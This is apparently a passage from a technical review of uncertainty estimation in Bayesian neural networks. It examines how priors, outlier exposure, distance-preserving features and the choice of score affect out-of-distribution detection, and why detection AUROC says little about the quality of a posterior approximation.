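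Gelada and Buckman are therefore right that claims of useful uncertainty need evidence about the prior, even though their main argument doesn't show that current priors are uninformative. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a simple weight prior inspired by image processing improved the function-space prior, but warns that a large dataset might overwhelm its effect. Data are less likely to overwhelm the prior along directions absent from the dataset, where a weight keeps its prior however large the dataset is. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) argues that no prior can suit every task, and *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists designing appropriate priors among the obstacles to using Bayesian neural networks.

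Performance on familiar data is a poor guide to choosing a prior. Silvestro and Andermann ranked priors by how well the networks balanced confident correct answers against confident mistakes on known classes, and this ranking did not match the one on unseen classes. For influenza, the normal prior ranked first on the known subtypes and last on the new ones.

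## What must be added to make uncertainty respond to novelty, and what it costs

Priors that fit familiar data equally well can behave very differently elsewhere, so a modeller who wants high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs has to add information that the labelled data don't contain. Some methods add a prior over functions, some add examples of unfamiliar inputs, and some constrain the features a network can learn. In each case, the modeller decides, directly or indirectly, what counts as novel.

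### A prior over functions

In *The Ridgelet Prior*, Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020) have the modeller choose a Gaussian process that suits the problem, then look for a prior on the network's weights that produces similar functions. They argue that the covariance between function values should typically fall quickly with distance, so that the variance rises away from the data. The usual independent priors on weights often don't produce this behaviour. A change of architecture can produce it, as the cosine network did, but each kernel then needs its own architecture.

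The ridgelet prior leaves the architecture alone. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ h(uⱼ·x + cⱼ), and a Gaussian process with mean zero, the construction goes as follows:

1. Draw the weights uⱼ and biases cⱼ of the hidden units from Gaussians.
2. Choose points z₁, …, z_D that cover the region where the prior should hold.
3. For any function g, calculate output weights that make the network approximate g. The ridgelet transform, a tool from harmonic analysis, gives the formula vⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ g(zᵢ), where Aⱼᵢ depends on hidden unit j and point zᵢ but not on g.
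4. Let g be a random function from the chosen Gaussian process, whose values at the points have covariance matrix K. The output weights then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance AKAᵀ, which becomes their prior.

Under this prior the output weights are correlated, and their distribution depends on the hidden units. Matsubara and colleagues think this dependence is probably essential for approximating a chosen covariance. They prove a bound on the approximation error for finite networks with one hidden layer. In their plots, the networks' functions look increasingly like those of the Gaussian process as the number of hidden units rises from 100 to 1,000 to 3,000, but networks with three hidden layers seem to need many more units. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

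The network imitates the RBF Gaussian process only in the region that the points cover. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this limit with functions from a network of 3,000 tanh units. A tanh unit levels off when its input is large, so every function in the prior is flat far enough from that region. Suppose the input is one-dimensional, all the units have levelled off by x = 10, and the prior variance there is 1. Every function then has the same value at 50 as at 10, so one label at 10, with noise variance 0.01, cuts the function variance at 50 from 1 to 0.0099. The Gaussian process would still have a variance of 1 at 50.

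Functional variational inference imposes the prior during training instead of building it into the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced a version of it in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). The method looks for a distribution q over functions that makes the following quantity large:

average over q of log p(labels | f) − KL(q(f(Z)) ‖ p(f(Z)))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Here it compares q with the chosen prior p through the function's values at a finite set of inputs Z. If an input in Z is so far from the training data that, under p, the labels give no information about the function's value there, only the KL term depends on that value. The best q then has exactly the prior's distribution at that input. At inputs unlike any in Z, the objective does not constrain q in this way,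 and the uncertainty depends on how the network extrapolates. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2022) made the KL term easier to calculate by treating the network as approximately linear in its weights, but they still had to choose the inputs at which to calculate it.

Hafner and colleagues' noise contrastive priors generate those inputs automatically by adding random noise to the training inputs. The network is then trained towards a wide predictive distribution at the noisy copies. These copies can surround the data fairly well when each input is a few measurements, but a noisy copy of an animal photograph is just a grainy picture of the same animal. Training the network to be uncertain about grainy pictures of cats doesn't teach it to be uncertain about foxes, and a user may well want it to recognise a cat in a grainy picture.

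Matsubara and colleagues note that the variational approaches lack theoretical guarantees, and often tie the user to one algorithm for approximating the posterior or need some of the training data to construct the prior. The ridgelet prior avoids these problems, but the modeller still has to choose a region of inputs for it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that every method in this family requires the modeller to specify a set of inputs on which to enforce the desired properties, and to cover that set with a finite sample. This is easy when the input is a single number, but for a 784-pixel image, even a grid with two brightness levels per pixel has about 10²³⁶ points.

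A modeller can sample a smaller set, such as natural photographs, but must then anticipate which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. D'Angelo and Henning therefore compare these methods to training on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They don't consider the need for such a set a defect, because they see no reason why Bayesian inference should detect OOD inputs. The infinite set of ReLU units described earlier requires no such sampling, but the variance it adds grows with distance from the origin, which may have little to do with the novelty a user cares about.

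### Examples of unfamiliar inputs

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, uses a second dataset of inputs on which the network should be uncertain. Training minimises

average loss on labelled data + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x) on outliers

where p_c(x) is the predicted probability of class c and there are K classes. The added term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K.

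Outlier exposure can be read as a change to the posterior. A digit classifier's ordinary likelihood has no factor for an image of a shirt. Outlier exposure in effect adds one, which multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by a number that is largest when the network with those weights gives every digit equal probability for that image.

The extra factor raises predictive entropy, but it can lower mutual information. For example, with two classes, the posterior may be divided among networks that output (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.5) on the outliers. The added term is 1.204 for either kind of confident network and 0.693 for an undecided one. With a weight of one per outlier, 100 outliers multiply the odds in favour of the undecided networks by exp(100 × 0.511), or about 10²². Almost every plausible network is then undecided about similar inputs, so the predictive entropy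 is 1 bit but the mutual information is close to zero, as for the two undecided models at the start.

When a network is trained to predict an even split across classes on outliers, its uncertainty about them is formally aleatoric, because the training objective treats that split as the right answer. The network has learned to recognise these inputs and give a prescribed response, whereas epistemic uncertainty arises when plausible models disagree because they lack data. A detector trained this way should therefore use predictive entropy or the maximum softmax probability.

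A "none" class, like the extra class that Rashid and colleagues added, expresses the same information more plainly. The modeller gives the outliers this label, and ordinary Bayesian inference then applies with no change to the loss. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried this and three other ways of including OOD data in Bayesian inference. They noted that Bayesian neural networks tended to detect OOD inputs less well than non-Bayesian methods, and suspected that this was because the best non-Bayesian methods trained on OOD examples.

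The results support that suspicion. Bayesian networks trained with OOD data were competitive with recent non-Bayesian methods. This is good evidence that the OOD examples help, but we can infer little from it about the posterior of a network trained without them.

A short calculation shows what the none class learns. Let familiar inputs have density p(x) and training outliers have density q(x), with equal numbers of each. The ideal probability of the none class is

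q(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

which rises with the ratio q(x)/p(x), the best possible score for separating familiar inputs from outliers like those in training.

If the novel inputs met in use come from a different distribution than the training outliers, the same score can rate them as less novel than familiar inputs. In the earlier example, with familiar inputs from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(2, 1), the ideal classifier gives the none class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(2 − 2x)) at input x. If the novel inputs instead come from N(−2, 1), a typical one at −2 gets a none probability of only 0.0025, compared with 0.12 for a familiar input at 0.

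In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues found a milder version of this failure in images. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a "none" class, then tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the none class, but it could not reliably place hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

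The experiment has only two classes of outliers, and practical outlier sets are far more varied. Li and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar the classes are from their names, which is a rough guide because names can be ambiguous. "Mouse", for example, is an animal in CIFAR-100 but can also mean a computer device. Still, the pattern matches the formula's prediction. Li and colleagues conclude that a none class needs training examples that represent the novel inputs expected in use. They say this is often unrealistic in applications such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects differ each time.

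Large-scale pretraining can unintentionally supply examples of supposedly novel classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately were generally better at detecting novel images, but among the most accurate models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on its classes.

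### What outlier exposure costs

Li and colleagues also measured how learning to be uncertain about outliers affects a network's classification. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. The outliers came from TIN-597, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, and α was 0.5.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. It didn't improve detection of MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted pictures, which show the familiar ten classes but come from other sources or have added corruption. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell as well.

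The choice of outliers may explain part of that loss. Two of the covariate-shift datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain ImageNet photographs of the familiar classes. A network trained to give uncertain predictions for ImageNet-style pictures of other things could easily give less confident predictions for an ImageNet-style picture of a cat. If so, a different outlier set might do less damage. The experiment used one architecture, one outlier set and one value of α, so it shows that the loss can be large, but not that every form of outlier exposure must cause it.

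If the owner of the earlier cat-and-dog classifier uses photographs of foxes as outliers, the network can learn to be uncertain about unfamiliar species. If the owner uses unlabelled infrared pictures, which include cats and dogs, the network learns to be uncertain about animals it could have recognised. Both sets of images are OOD, but only the first suits a user who wants the classifier to work at night.

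### Features that keep inputs apart

A modeller can also try to ensure the network can tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, without specifying the unfamiliar ones. Networks trained only to separate classes often discard differences that don't help with the task, as in the earlier experiment where dogs had nearly the same features as cats. Researchers call this feature collapse.

The usual remedy is to require the feature map h to preserve distances approximately:

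a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants a and b. The lower bound prevents collapse. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

Spectral normalisation is a common way to encourage this. It limits how much a layer can stretch any distance by rescaling the layer's weight matrix, using the matrix's largest singular value. By itself this gives only an upper bound, since a layer that outputs a constant satisfies it. The lower bound comes from combining it with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes x + g(x), and g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

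(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The bounds weaken quickly with depth. With c = 0.9 and ten blocks, distances can shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰ or grow by a factor of about 613. Many image networks also contain layers that reduce the number of dimensions. If such a layer is linear, it must send some different inputs to the same output, so the lower bound can't hold for every pair of inputs.

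The distance in these inequalities is usually pixel distance, which was a poor guide to similarity for the RBF kernel. In the earlier example, the image of a vertical line was 6.3 from a copy shifted sideways by one pixel but only 4.5 from a blank image. With one block and c = 0.5, the distance from the original in feature space can be anywhere from 3.2 to 9.5 for the shifted copy and from 2.2 to 6.7 for the blank image. The network can therefore learn the better ordering, with the shifted copy closer to the original than the blank image is, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

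Three methods from 2020 and 2021 use distance-preserving features. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, gives each class a centre in feature space and uses an RBF kernel to score an input by its closeness to the nearest centre. It penalises the network when the output's sensitivity to the input is too high or too low, rather than using spectral normalisation. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from a group mostly at Google, puts an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on top of the features. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), also from OATML, trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation and residual connections, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It uses the density of the resulting mixture to detect unfamiliar inputs and the entropy of the softmax output to measure ambiguity.

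Of these, only SNGP bases its score on a posterior over functions. With the features fixed, its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process model, so the earlier analysis of the RBF kernel roughly applies, but with distances measured between features instead of inputs. In the regression example with a length scale of 1 and noise variance 0.01, a dog with the same features as a labelled cat has a function variance of 0.0099. If the network keeps the dog three length scales away from the cat and all other training examples, the variance is about 1. This is posterior uncertainty about the label, given those features. It responds to novelty because the modeller chose both the RBF kernel and a network that keeps distant inputs apart.

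DUQ and DDU don't represent a posterior over functions. DDU's score comes from a model of p(h(x)), the density of the inputs' features h(x). Adding the million unlabelled infrared pictures from the earlier example would change this density but not the posterior over the label model. Both scores can detect novelty well, but their success is not evidence that posterior uncertainty does.

Measuring feature density separately from epistemic uncertainty avoids one of the problems with growing training sets. As photographs of cats and dogs are added, epistemic uncertainty about the label of a horse photograph may shrink towards zero, but the fitted feature density there settles towards a fixed value, provided the features stay the same. The density score still has the problems of density models, including their dependence on the coordinates, and it needs features in which horses and cats differ.

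Li and colleagues tested whether combining feature scores with label uncertainty overcomes the weaknesses of each. Their simplest combination adds the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax score after putting them on a common scale. It improved detection for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage over one of the scores alone on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. Virtual-logit matching, a more elaborate combination, was also inconsistent. When neither the features nor the outputs distinguish a novel image, combining them can't recover the difference. These experiments didn't use distance-preserving networks, so they don't show how much those networks would help.

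Preserving distance also conflicts with a common aim in designing classifiers, which is to ignore changes that don't affect the label. Designers encourage this with convolutions and altered training images. If a network gave the infrared and daytime pictures of a cat the same features, it would generalise well, but no score based on those features could flag the infrared picture. The lower bound on distance rules out this kind of invariance.

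### Does better generalisation mean worse detection?

D'Angelo and Henning argue that this tension can be a general feature of Bayesian models. Prior knowledge improves generalisation by ruling out functions, but high uncertainty on OOD inputs depends on many different functions still fitting the data. Adding accurate prior knowledge may therefore remove the disagreement between functions that is needed to detect OOD inputs.

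In their example, they drew 35 training inputs between 0 and 12.5, about two periods of a sine curve. They fitted one Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which encodes only that the function is smooth, and another with a periodic kernel (exp-sine-squared), which encodes that the function repeats.

| | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.111 ± 0.007 | 0.094 ± 0.006 |
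| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 ± 0.5 | −23.5 ± 0.4 |
| Mean squared test error | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |

The periodic kernel did better on all three measures. The difference in test error is small relative to the spread, so the marginal likelihood is stronger evidence. Its logarithm was about 4.1 higher for the periodic model, which means the observed labels had roughly 58 times the probability density under that model.

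D'Angelo and Henning also compared the kernels using a PAC-Bayes bound. With a chosen probability, the expected loss on new inputs from the training distribution is no higher than this bound. The bound increases with the training loss and with the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior, so it is tighter when the prior already gives high probability to the right functions. With 35 training points, a training loss of 0.1 and their settings for the bound, increasing the divergence from 5 to 15 would raise the bound from 0.40 to 0.59. The periodic kernel had the lower bound in their experiment.

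If the aim is detection, the order reverses outside the training interval. The RBF model returns to its prior variance within a few length scales. If the periodic kernel has a fixed period of 2π, every function in its prior has the same value at x = 100 as at x = 100 − 28π ≈ 12.04, which is inside the training interval. The function variance is therefore the same at both inputs.

Whether the periodic model's low uncertainty at 100 is a failure depends on whether the curve really continues that far. If it does, its value there is sin(100) = −0.51, and the model can predict this as accurately as it predicts the value at 12.04. High uncertainty about the label would then be unwarranted, even though the input is far outside the training range. Similarly, someone who knows how to add can be confident about the sum of two numbers that nobody has added before. The assumption of periodicity that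 makes the prediction accurate would also keep the uncertainty low, so a detector based on that uncertainty would not flag the input.

If the curve doesn't continue, or its period differs slightly from the assumed one, the confidence is misplaced. Suppose the true period is 6.30 instead of 6.28. Over the training interval the two curves never differ by more than about 0.03, which a little noise would hide. At x = 100 they differ by 0.21, and at x = 1,000 by 1.82.

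A prior that includes uncertainty about the period deals with this while keeping the function periodic. Let the function be sin(ωx), with a Gaussian posterior for ω whose standard deviation is 0.01. The function variance, averaged over nearby positions in the cycle, is approximately ½(1 − exp(−(0.01x)²)). It rises with distance, from 0.008 at x = 12.5 to 0.32 at x = 100 and 0.50 at x = 1,000.

The modeller can also choose a prior that allows for the pattern ending. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 to functions that are periodic everywhere, and 0.1 to functions that behave the same way up to x = 12.5 but vary independently of that pattern well beyond it, with mean 0 and variance 1. Labels from the training interval have the same probability under both hypotheses, so training leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Even if the labels determine the periodic part completely, the posterior variance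 at x = 100 is about 0.12. The marginal likelihood, the test error on the training interval and the PAC-Bayes bound are the same as under the purely periodic prior.

Good generalisation within the training distribution doesn't require confidence outside it. The measures in D'Angelo and Henning's comparison don't depend on what the functions do beyond 12.5. Their example shows that a natural way of encoding knowledge, assuming that a pattern holds at every input, can remove uncertainty outside the data. This supports their claim, which is only that the two aims can conflict.

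The conflict is unavoidable when a modeller wants knowledge to carry over to the novel inputs themselves. By the earlier identity for mutual information, each bit of information that the training labels provide about the label at x removes, on average, one bit of epistemic uncertainty about that label. If the prior uncertainty about an infrared picture's label is 1 bit and the daytime labels provide 0.95 bits of information about it, 0.05 bits remain. A model that has learned to recognise infrared cats from daytime ones can't also have high epistemic uncertainty about them. The priors that shrink the weights of dead pixels involve the same trade-off between generalising to novel inputs and being uncertain about them.

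The same classifier can still be uncertain about a fox, but it needs a prior or training examples that make lighting irrelevant to the label and an unfamiliar species relevant. Li and colleagues likewise recommend choosing deliberately between generalising to an altered input and detecting it, because in many applications it is more important for a network to handle noisy images or scans from a different hospital's scanner than to flag them.

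An application that needs both predictive uncertainty and a measure of novelty can compute them as two separate scores. In the sine-curve example, a user can keep the periodic model for its predictions and separately check whether x lies between 0 and 12.5. The check flags x = 100 without changing the prediction there or the test error of 0.014. There is no such simple check for photographs, so the user has to build a detector and decide which differences between pictures it should respond to.

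## What an out-of-distribution detection score shows about a posterior

When researchers propose a new way to approximate a Bayesian network's posterior, they often report how well its uncertainty separates familiar inputs from an unfamiliar dataset. A high AUROC is direct evidence that the method detects that dataset. To treat it as evidence that the method also approximates the posterior well, we have to assume three more things:

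1. The exact posterior detects these unfamiliar inputs well.
2. Approximations closer to the exact posterior detect them better.
3. Nothing else about the method, such as its features or its OOD score, explains the result.

### What the exact posterior would score

D'Angelo and Henning argue that we can't use results on an OOD task to judge how good an approximation to a posterior is unless we know how well the exact posterior does on that task. Suppose two approximations to the same posterior have AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.95 on some test. The one with 0.95 is the better detector, but if the exact posterior would have scored 0.70, the one with 0.72 matches it more closely.

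The exact posterior's score also depends on the prior. In the Gaussian process tests on pairs of digits, the AUROC for clothing varied with the kernel, which is part of the prior, even though inference was always exact. A perfect approximation to the lowest-scoring posterior could therefore score lower than a mediocre approximation to one of the others.

For a modern image network, the best available estimate of the posterior comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which ran HMC on a 20-layer network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Three chains (separate runs of the sampler) produced 720 samples of the weights. This took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, so the study presents HMC as a research tool, not a practical method.

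The study used the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction as its OOD score. It compared HMC with a deep ensemble and two specialised detectors that use no posterior. One, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters each input before scoring it. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance between features.

| AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
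| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the ensemble on both datasets, though only barely on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that closer approximations detect better. But the Mahalanobis distance scored higher than HMC without involving a posterior, so AUROC doesn't measure closeness to the posterior. A higher score therefore wouldn't show that a new inference method approximates the posterior better. A method that scored 0.95 on house numbers would be a better detector than HMC, but its score would be further from HMC's than the ensemble's is.

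The study doesn't report OOD detection for approximations that need less computation, such as mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which draws samples using small batches of data. It does compare them with HMC on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption. HMC had the best accuracy and likelihood on clean photographs but was the worst of the five methods on corrupted ones. When the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network did better. Judging inference by robustness to corruption would therefore rank the closest approximation to the posterior last. Deliberately making the posterior too narrow improved HMC's results on corrupted images.

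A more direct test compares each method's predictions with HMC's. In the study, the ensemble's predictions were about as close to HMC's as SGLD's were, and closer than those of mean-field variational inference.

HMC only approximates the exact posterior. A standard check on it compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each chain. A ratio near 1 suggests that the chains have explored the same distribution. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had a ratio below 1.1, but some individual weights had very large ratios, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. The predicted probabilities were for ordinary test photographs, so the check gives little information about whether the chains would agree on images of house numbers.

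*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) reports that even state-of-the-art inference with impractical amounts of computation does not represent the posterior faithfully. The AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.881 are therefore estimates, and they apply to one network with one prior and a score that doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

### A failure that does come from the approximation

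Some approximations lose uncertainty that the exact posterior has. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Foong, Burt and colleagues proved this for dropout and mean-field Gaussian approximations in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for inputs in the gap between two clusters of training data.

With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, uⱼx + cⱼ)

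Dropout keeps the weights fixed and switches off hidden units at random. The function variance is then proportional to

Σⱼ vⱼ² max(0, uⱼx + cⱼ)²

Each term is zero on one side of some point and rises as a parabola on the other. It is therefore convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance halfway between two clusters can't exceed the average of the variances at the clusters. The variance can still grow outside the range of the data, as it did when Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated the carbon dioxide record.

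For a mean-field Gaussian, take clusters at −5 and 5 and any input x between them:

1. The weights are independent, so the function variance is the variance of b plus a separate contribution from each hidden unit.
2. The quantity uⱼx + cⱼ has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean changes linearly with x, and its variance is smallest at x = 0.
3. A unit's contribution rises with both this mean and this variance.
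4. At one of the two clusters, the mean is at least as high as it is at x. The variance is at least as high at both clusters. The unit therefore contributes at least as much at one of the clusters as it does at x.
5. Adding up the units gives Var f(x) ≤ Var f(−5) + Var f(5).

In the earlier calculation for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one label at −5 and one at 5, the exact posterior variance was 0.02 at each label and 0.93 at 0, in the middle of the gap. A mean-field approximation that matched the variance at the labels could have a variance of at most 0.04 at 0, however many hidden units it had. The exact value is about 23 times as large, so the approximation would be responsible for the missing uncertainty.

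AUROC could miss this failure. A mean-field approximation with a variance of 0.04 in the gap and 0.02 at the training inputs still ranks the gap as more uncertain, so its AUROC is 1, the same as the exact posterior's. Dropout is more limited because at least one of the two training inputs must have a variance at least as high as input 0's. Its AUROC for separating input 0 from the training inputs therefore can't exceed 0.5.

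The limits don't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with at least two hidden layers, both kinds of approximation can represent almost any pattern of variance, although variational training often failed to find a suitable one in their experiments. Sharma and colleagues note that the mean-field part of this result relies on letting the variance of some weights shrink to zero.

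In the two-cluster problem, the exact posterior has high variance where the novel inputs lie, so an approximation that fails to detect them must be inaccurate. But successful detection doesn't show that an approximation is accurate, even in this problem.

### A wrong posterior with a perfect score

An error in the posterior can also improve detection. Take the model

f(x) = wx + v max(0, 2 − x)

with 100 training inputs spread evenly over the interval from 4 to 6 and noise of variance 1. The novel inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1. The prior on w is a standard normal. The prior on v has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, because the modeller is almost sure that the line continues straight below 2.

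The second term is zero at every training input, so the labels give no information about v, and the exact posterior for v is the same as its prior. Suppose a faulty inference method gets the posterior for w exactly right but gives v a standard deviation of 1, which is 100 times too large.

| | Function variance at 5 | Function variance at 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.0099 | 0.00032 | 0 |
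| Faulty approximation | 0.0099 | 2.25 | 1 |

The faulty method detects every novel input, while the exact posterior assigns every novel input less uncertainty than any familiar one. No test on familiar inputs could reveal the faulty method's error, because both methods make identical predictions on them. If the modeller's prior is right, so is the low variance at 0.5, where the exact posterior's typical error is only about 0.018.

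A theorem by Sharma and colleagues implies that ordinary neural networks allow similar constructions. For n-dimensional outputs and inputs from a closed, bounded region, they prove that a wide enough network with fixed weights and only n random biases can match any continuous conditional distribution of outputs as closely as desired.

The proof starts from the fact that a random output can always be written as a function of the input and independent noise. For a single output with mean zero and standard deviation s(x), the function is s(x)η, where η is standard normal noise. A random bias supplies η, and the rest of the network approximates the function. The distribution of η does not have to be learned from data.

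A designer could therefore make s(x) equal to 0.1 on familiar inputs and 1 on a chosen unfamiliar dataset, provided the two don't overlap. The network, with fixed weights and one random bias, would have an AUROC of 1, but the designer would have chosen its function variance rather than derived it from Bayes' rule. Sharma and colleagues use the theorem for a different purpose, to argue that networks need only a little randomness to make expressive predictions.

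Their experiments also suggest that fuller inference doesn't reliably improve performance. Across eight datasets and four kinds of inference, including HMC and mean-field variational inference, they found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random. Networks with only some random weights performed as well as fully random ones, and sometimes better. In one small network, inference over the first hidden layer alone represented uncertainty as well as inference over every weight, and training was about seven times faster.

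### How the choice of score changes the result

Predictive entropy is the sum of the individual models' average entropy and the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the models. A method can therefore detect novel inputs by predictive entropy even when the models disagree no more on them than on familiar inputs. Suppose the models' average entropy is 0.1 bits for each familiar image and 0.5 bits for each blurry unfamiliar one, while the mutual information is 0.02 bits for the familiar images and 0.01 for the unfamiliar ones. Predictive entropy is then 0.12 bits for a familiar image and 0.51 for an unfamiliar one, so it gives an AUROC of 1, while mutual information gives an AUROC of 0.

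A single network with entropies of 0.1 and 0.5 bits would also have an AUROC of 1, so the result is no evidence about the posterior. Entropy can also make a good posterior look bad, because a familiar but ambiguous image can have higher entropy than an unfamiliar one. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) criticised predictive entropy for this reason in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection: Entropy Considered Harmful*. The choice of score can matter a great deal. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment, entropy did far better than mutual information computed from the same weight samples.

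Even measures that all aim at epistemic uncertainty can differ. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into a contribution from each class, so that a doctor could see whether the models disagree about a dangerous condition or a harmless one. Class k contributes approximately

Var(p_k) / (2 × mean of p_k)

where p_k is the probability that a model assigns to class k, and the mean and variance are across the posterior. For the earlier pair of models with outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class contributes 0.16/(2 × 0.5) = 0.16. The total of 0.32 is in natural units and equals 0.46 bits, compared with the exact mutual information of 0.53 bits.

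They then summed these contributions to get an OOD score and compared it with three other scores computed from the same posterior. One network was trained to classify clothing, and its OOD inputs were cursive Japanese characters. The other was trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from 44 measurements, and its OOD inputs were data from newborns.

| AUROC | Japanese characters | Newborns |
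|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Sum of the class variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of the class contributions | 0.735 | 0.815 |

For newborns, changing the score while keeping the same posterior changed the AUROC by as much as 0.127. Replacing the Bayesian network with a deep ensemble had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC of mutual information from 0.802 to 0.752. If one paper evaluates its method with maximum softmax probability and another uses mutual information, the difference between their AUROCs could come entirely from the score.

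Toure and Stephens present these results as a comparison of scores within one posterior, on the shifts they tested. They do not claim that any score reliably detects OOD inputs in general. Their comparison avoids the problems with inferring posterior quality because every score uses the same posterior.

The best score under one approximation is not always the best under another. In a different experiment, Toure and Stephens used uncertainty to decide which photographs of diabetic patients' eyes a network should refer to a doctor. They measured how often the network missed serious disease among the cases it kept, averaged over different referral rates. With variational inference, the best score used the largest contribution from any serious class and had an error of 0.285. With dropout, that score's error rose to 0.419, while the error of a score based on confusion between serious and harmless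 classes fell from 0.416 to 0.197.

### Detection as a proxy for epistemic quality

*probly*, a software package and benchmark, describes OOD detection as "a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty" and compares 23 methods across its ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests. That description is a looser claim than one about posterior approximation, since many of the methods don't approximate a posterior.

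For ImageNet, each method started from the same kind of pretrained ResNet-50. The benchmark separates "near" datasets, whose images resemble the training classes, from "far" ones. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, rescaled logits | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
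| Variational Bayesian network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |

The two credal methods have the highest scores. They represent uncertainty by a set of possible predictions instead of a probability distribution over models. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, without further training. For each class, it finds the lowest and highest probability the ten networks give, and its set contains every prediction within those ranges. Its OOD score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. The wrapper beats the ensemble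 in all four columns with the same networks, so the gain must come from how it turns their outputs into a score.

An even simpler change is to divide all of a single network's logits by one number, chosen to make its probabilities more accurate on held-out familiar images. On the far ImageNet datasets, this raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.803, well above the scores for dropout and the variational Bayesian network. Since there is only one network, disagreement between models can't explain the improvement.

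The variational Bayesian network did worse than the single network in every column, though the difference on the far ImageNet datasets is negligible. Its approximation to the posterior may be poor, or the approximation may be good and the exact posterior may detect these datasets badly. The table can't show which explanation is right because nobody knows what the exact posterior would score, a gap that D'Angelo and Henning identified.

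The rankings also depend on the datasets. The Laplace approximation beat the single network on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The feature-density method scored far below the single network on the near ImageNet datasets and above it everywhere else. These reversals aren't contradictory, since an approximation's quality may differ between networks. But a paper that tested only one pair of datasets could have ranked either method above or below the single network, depending on the pair.

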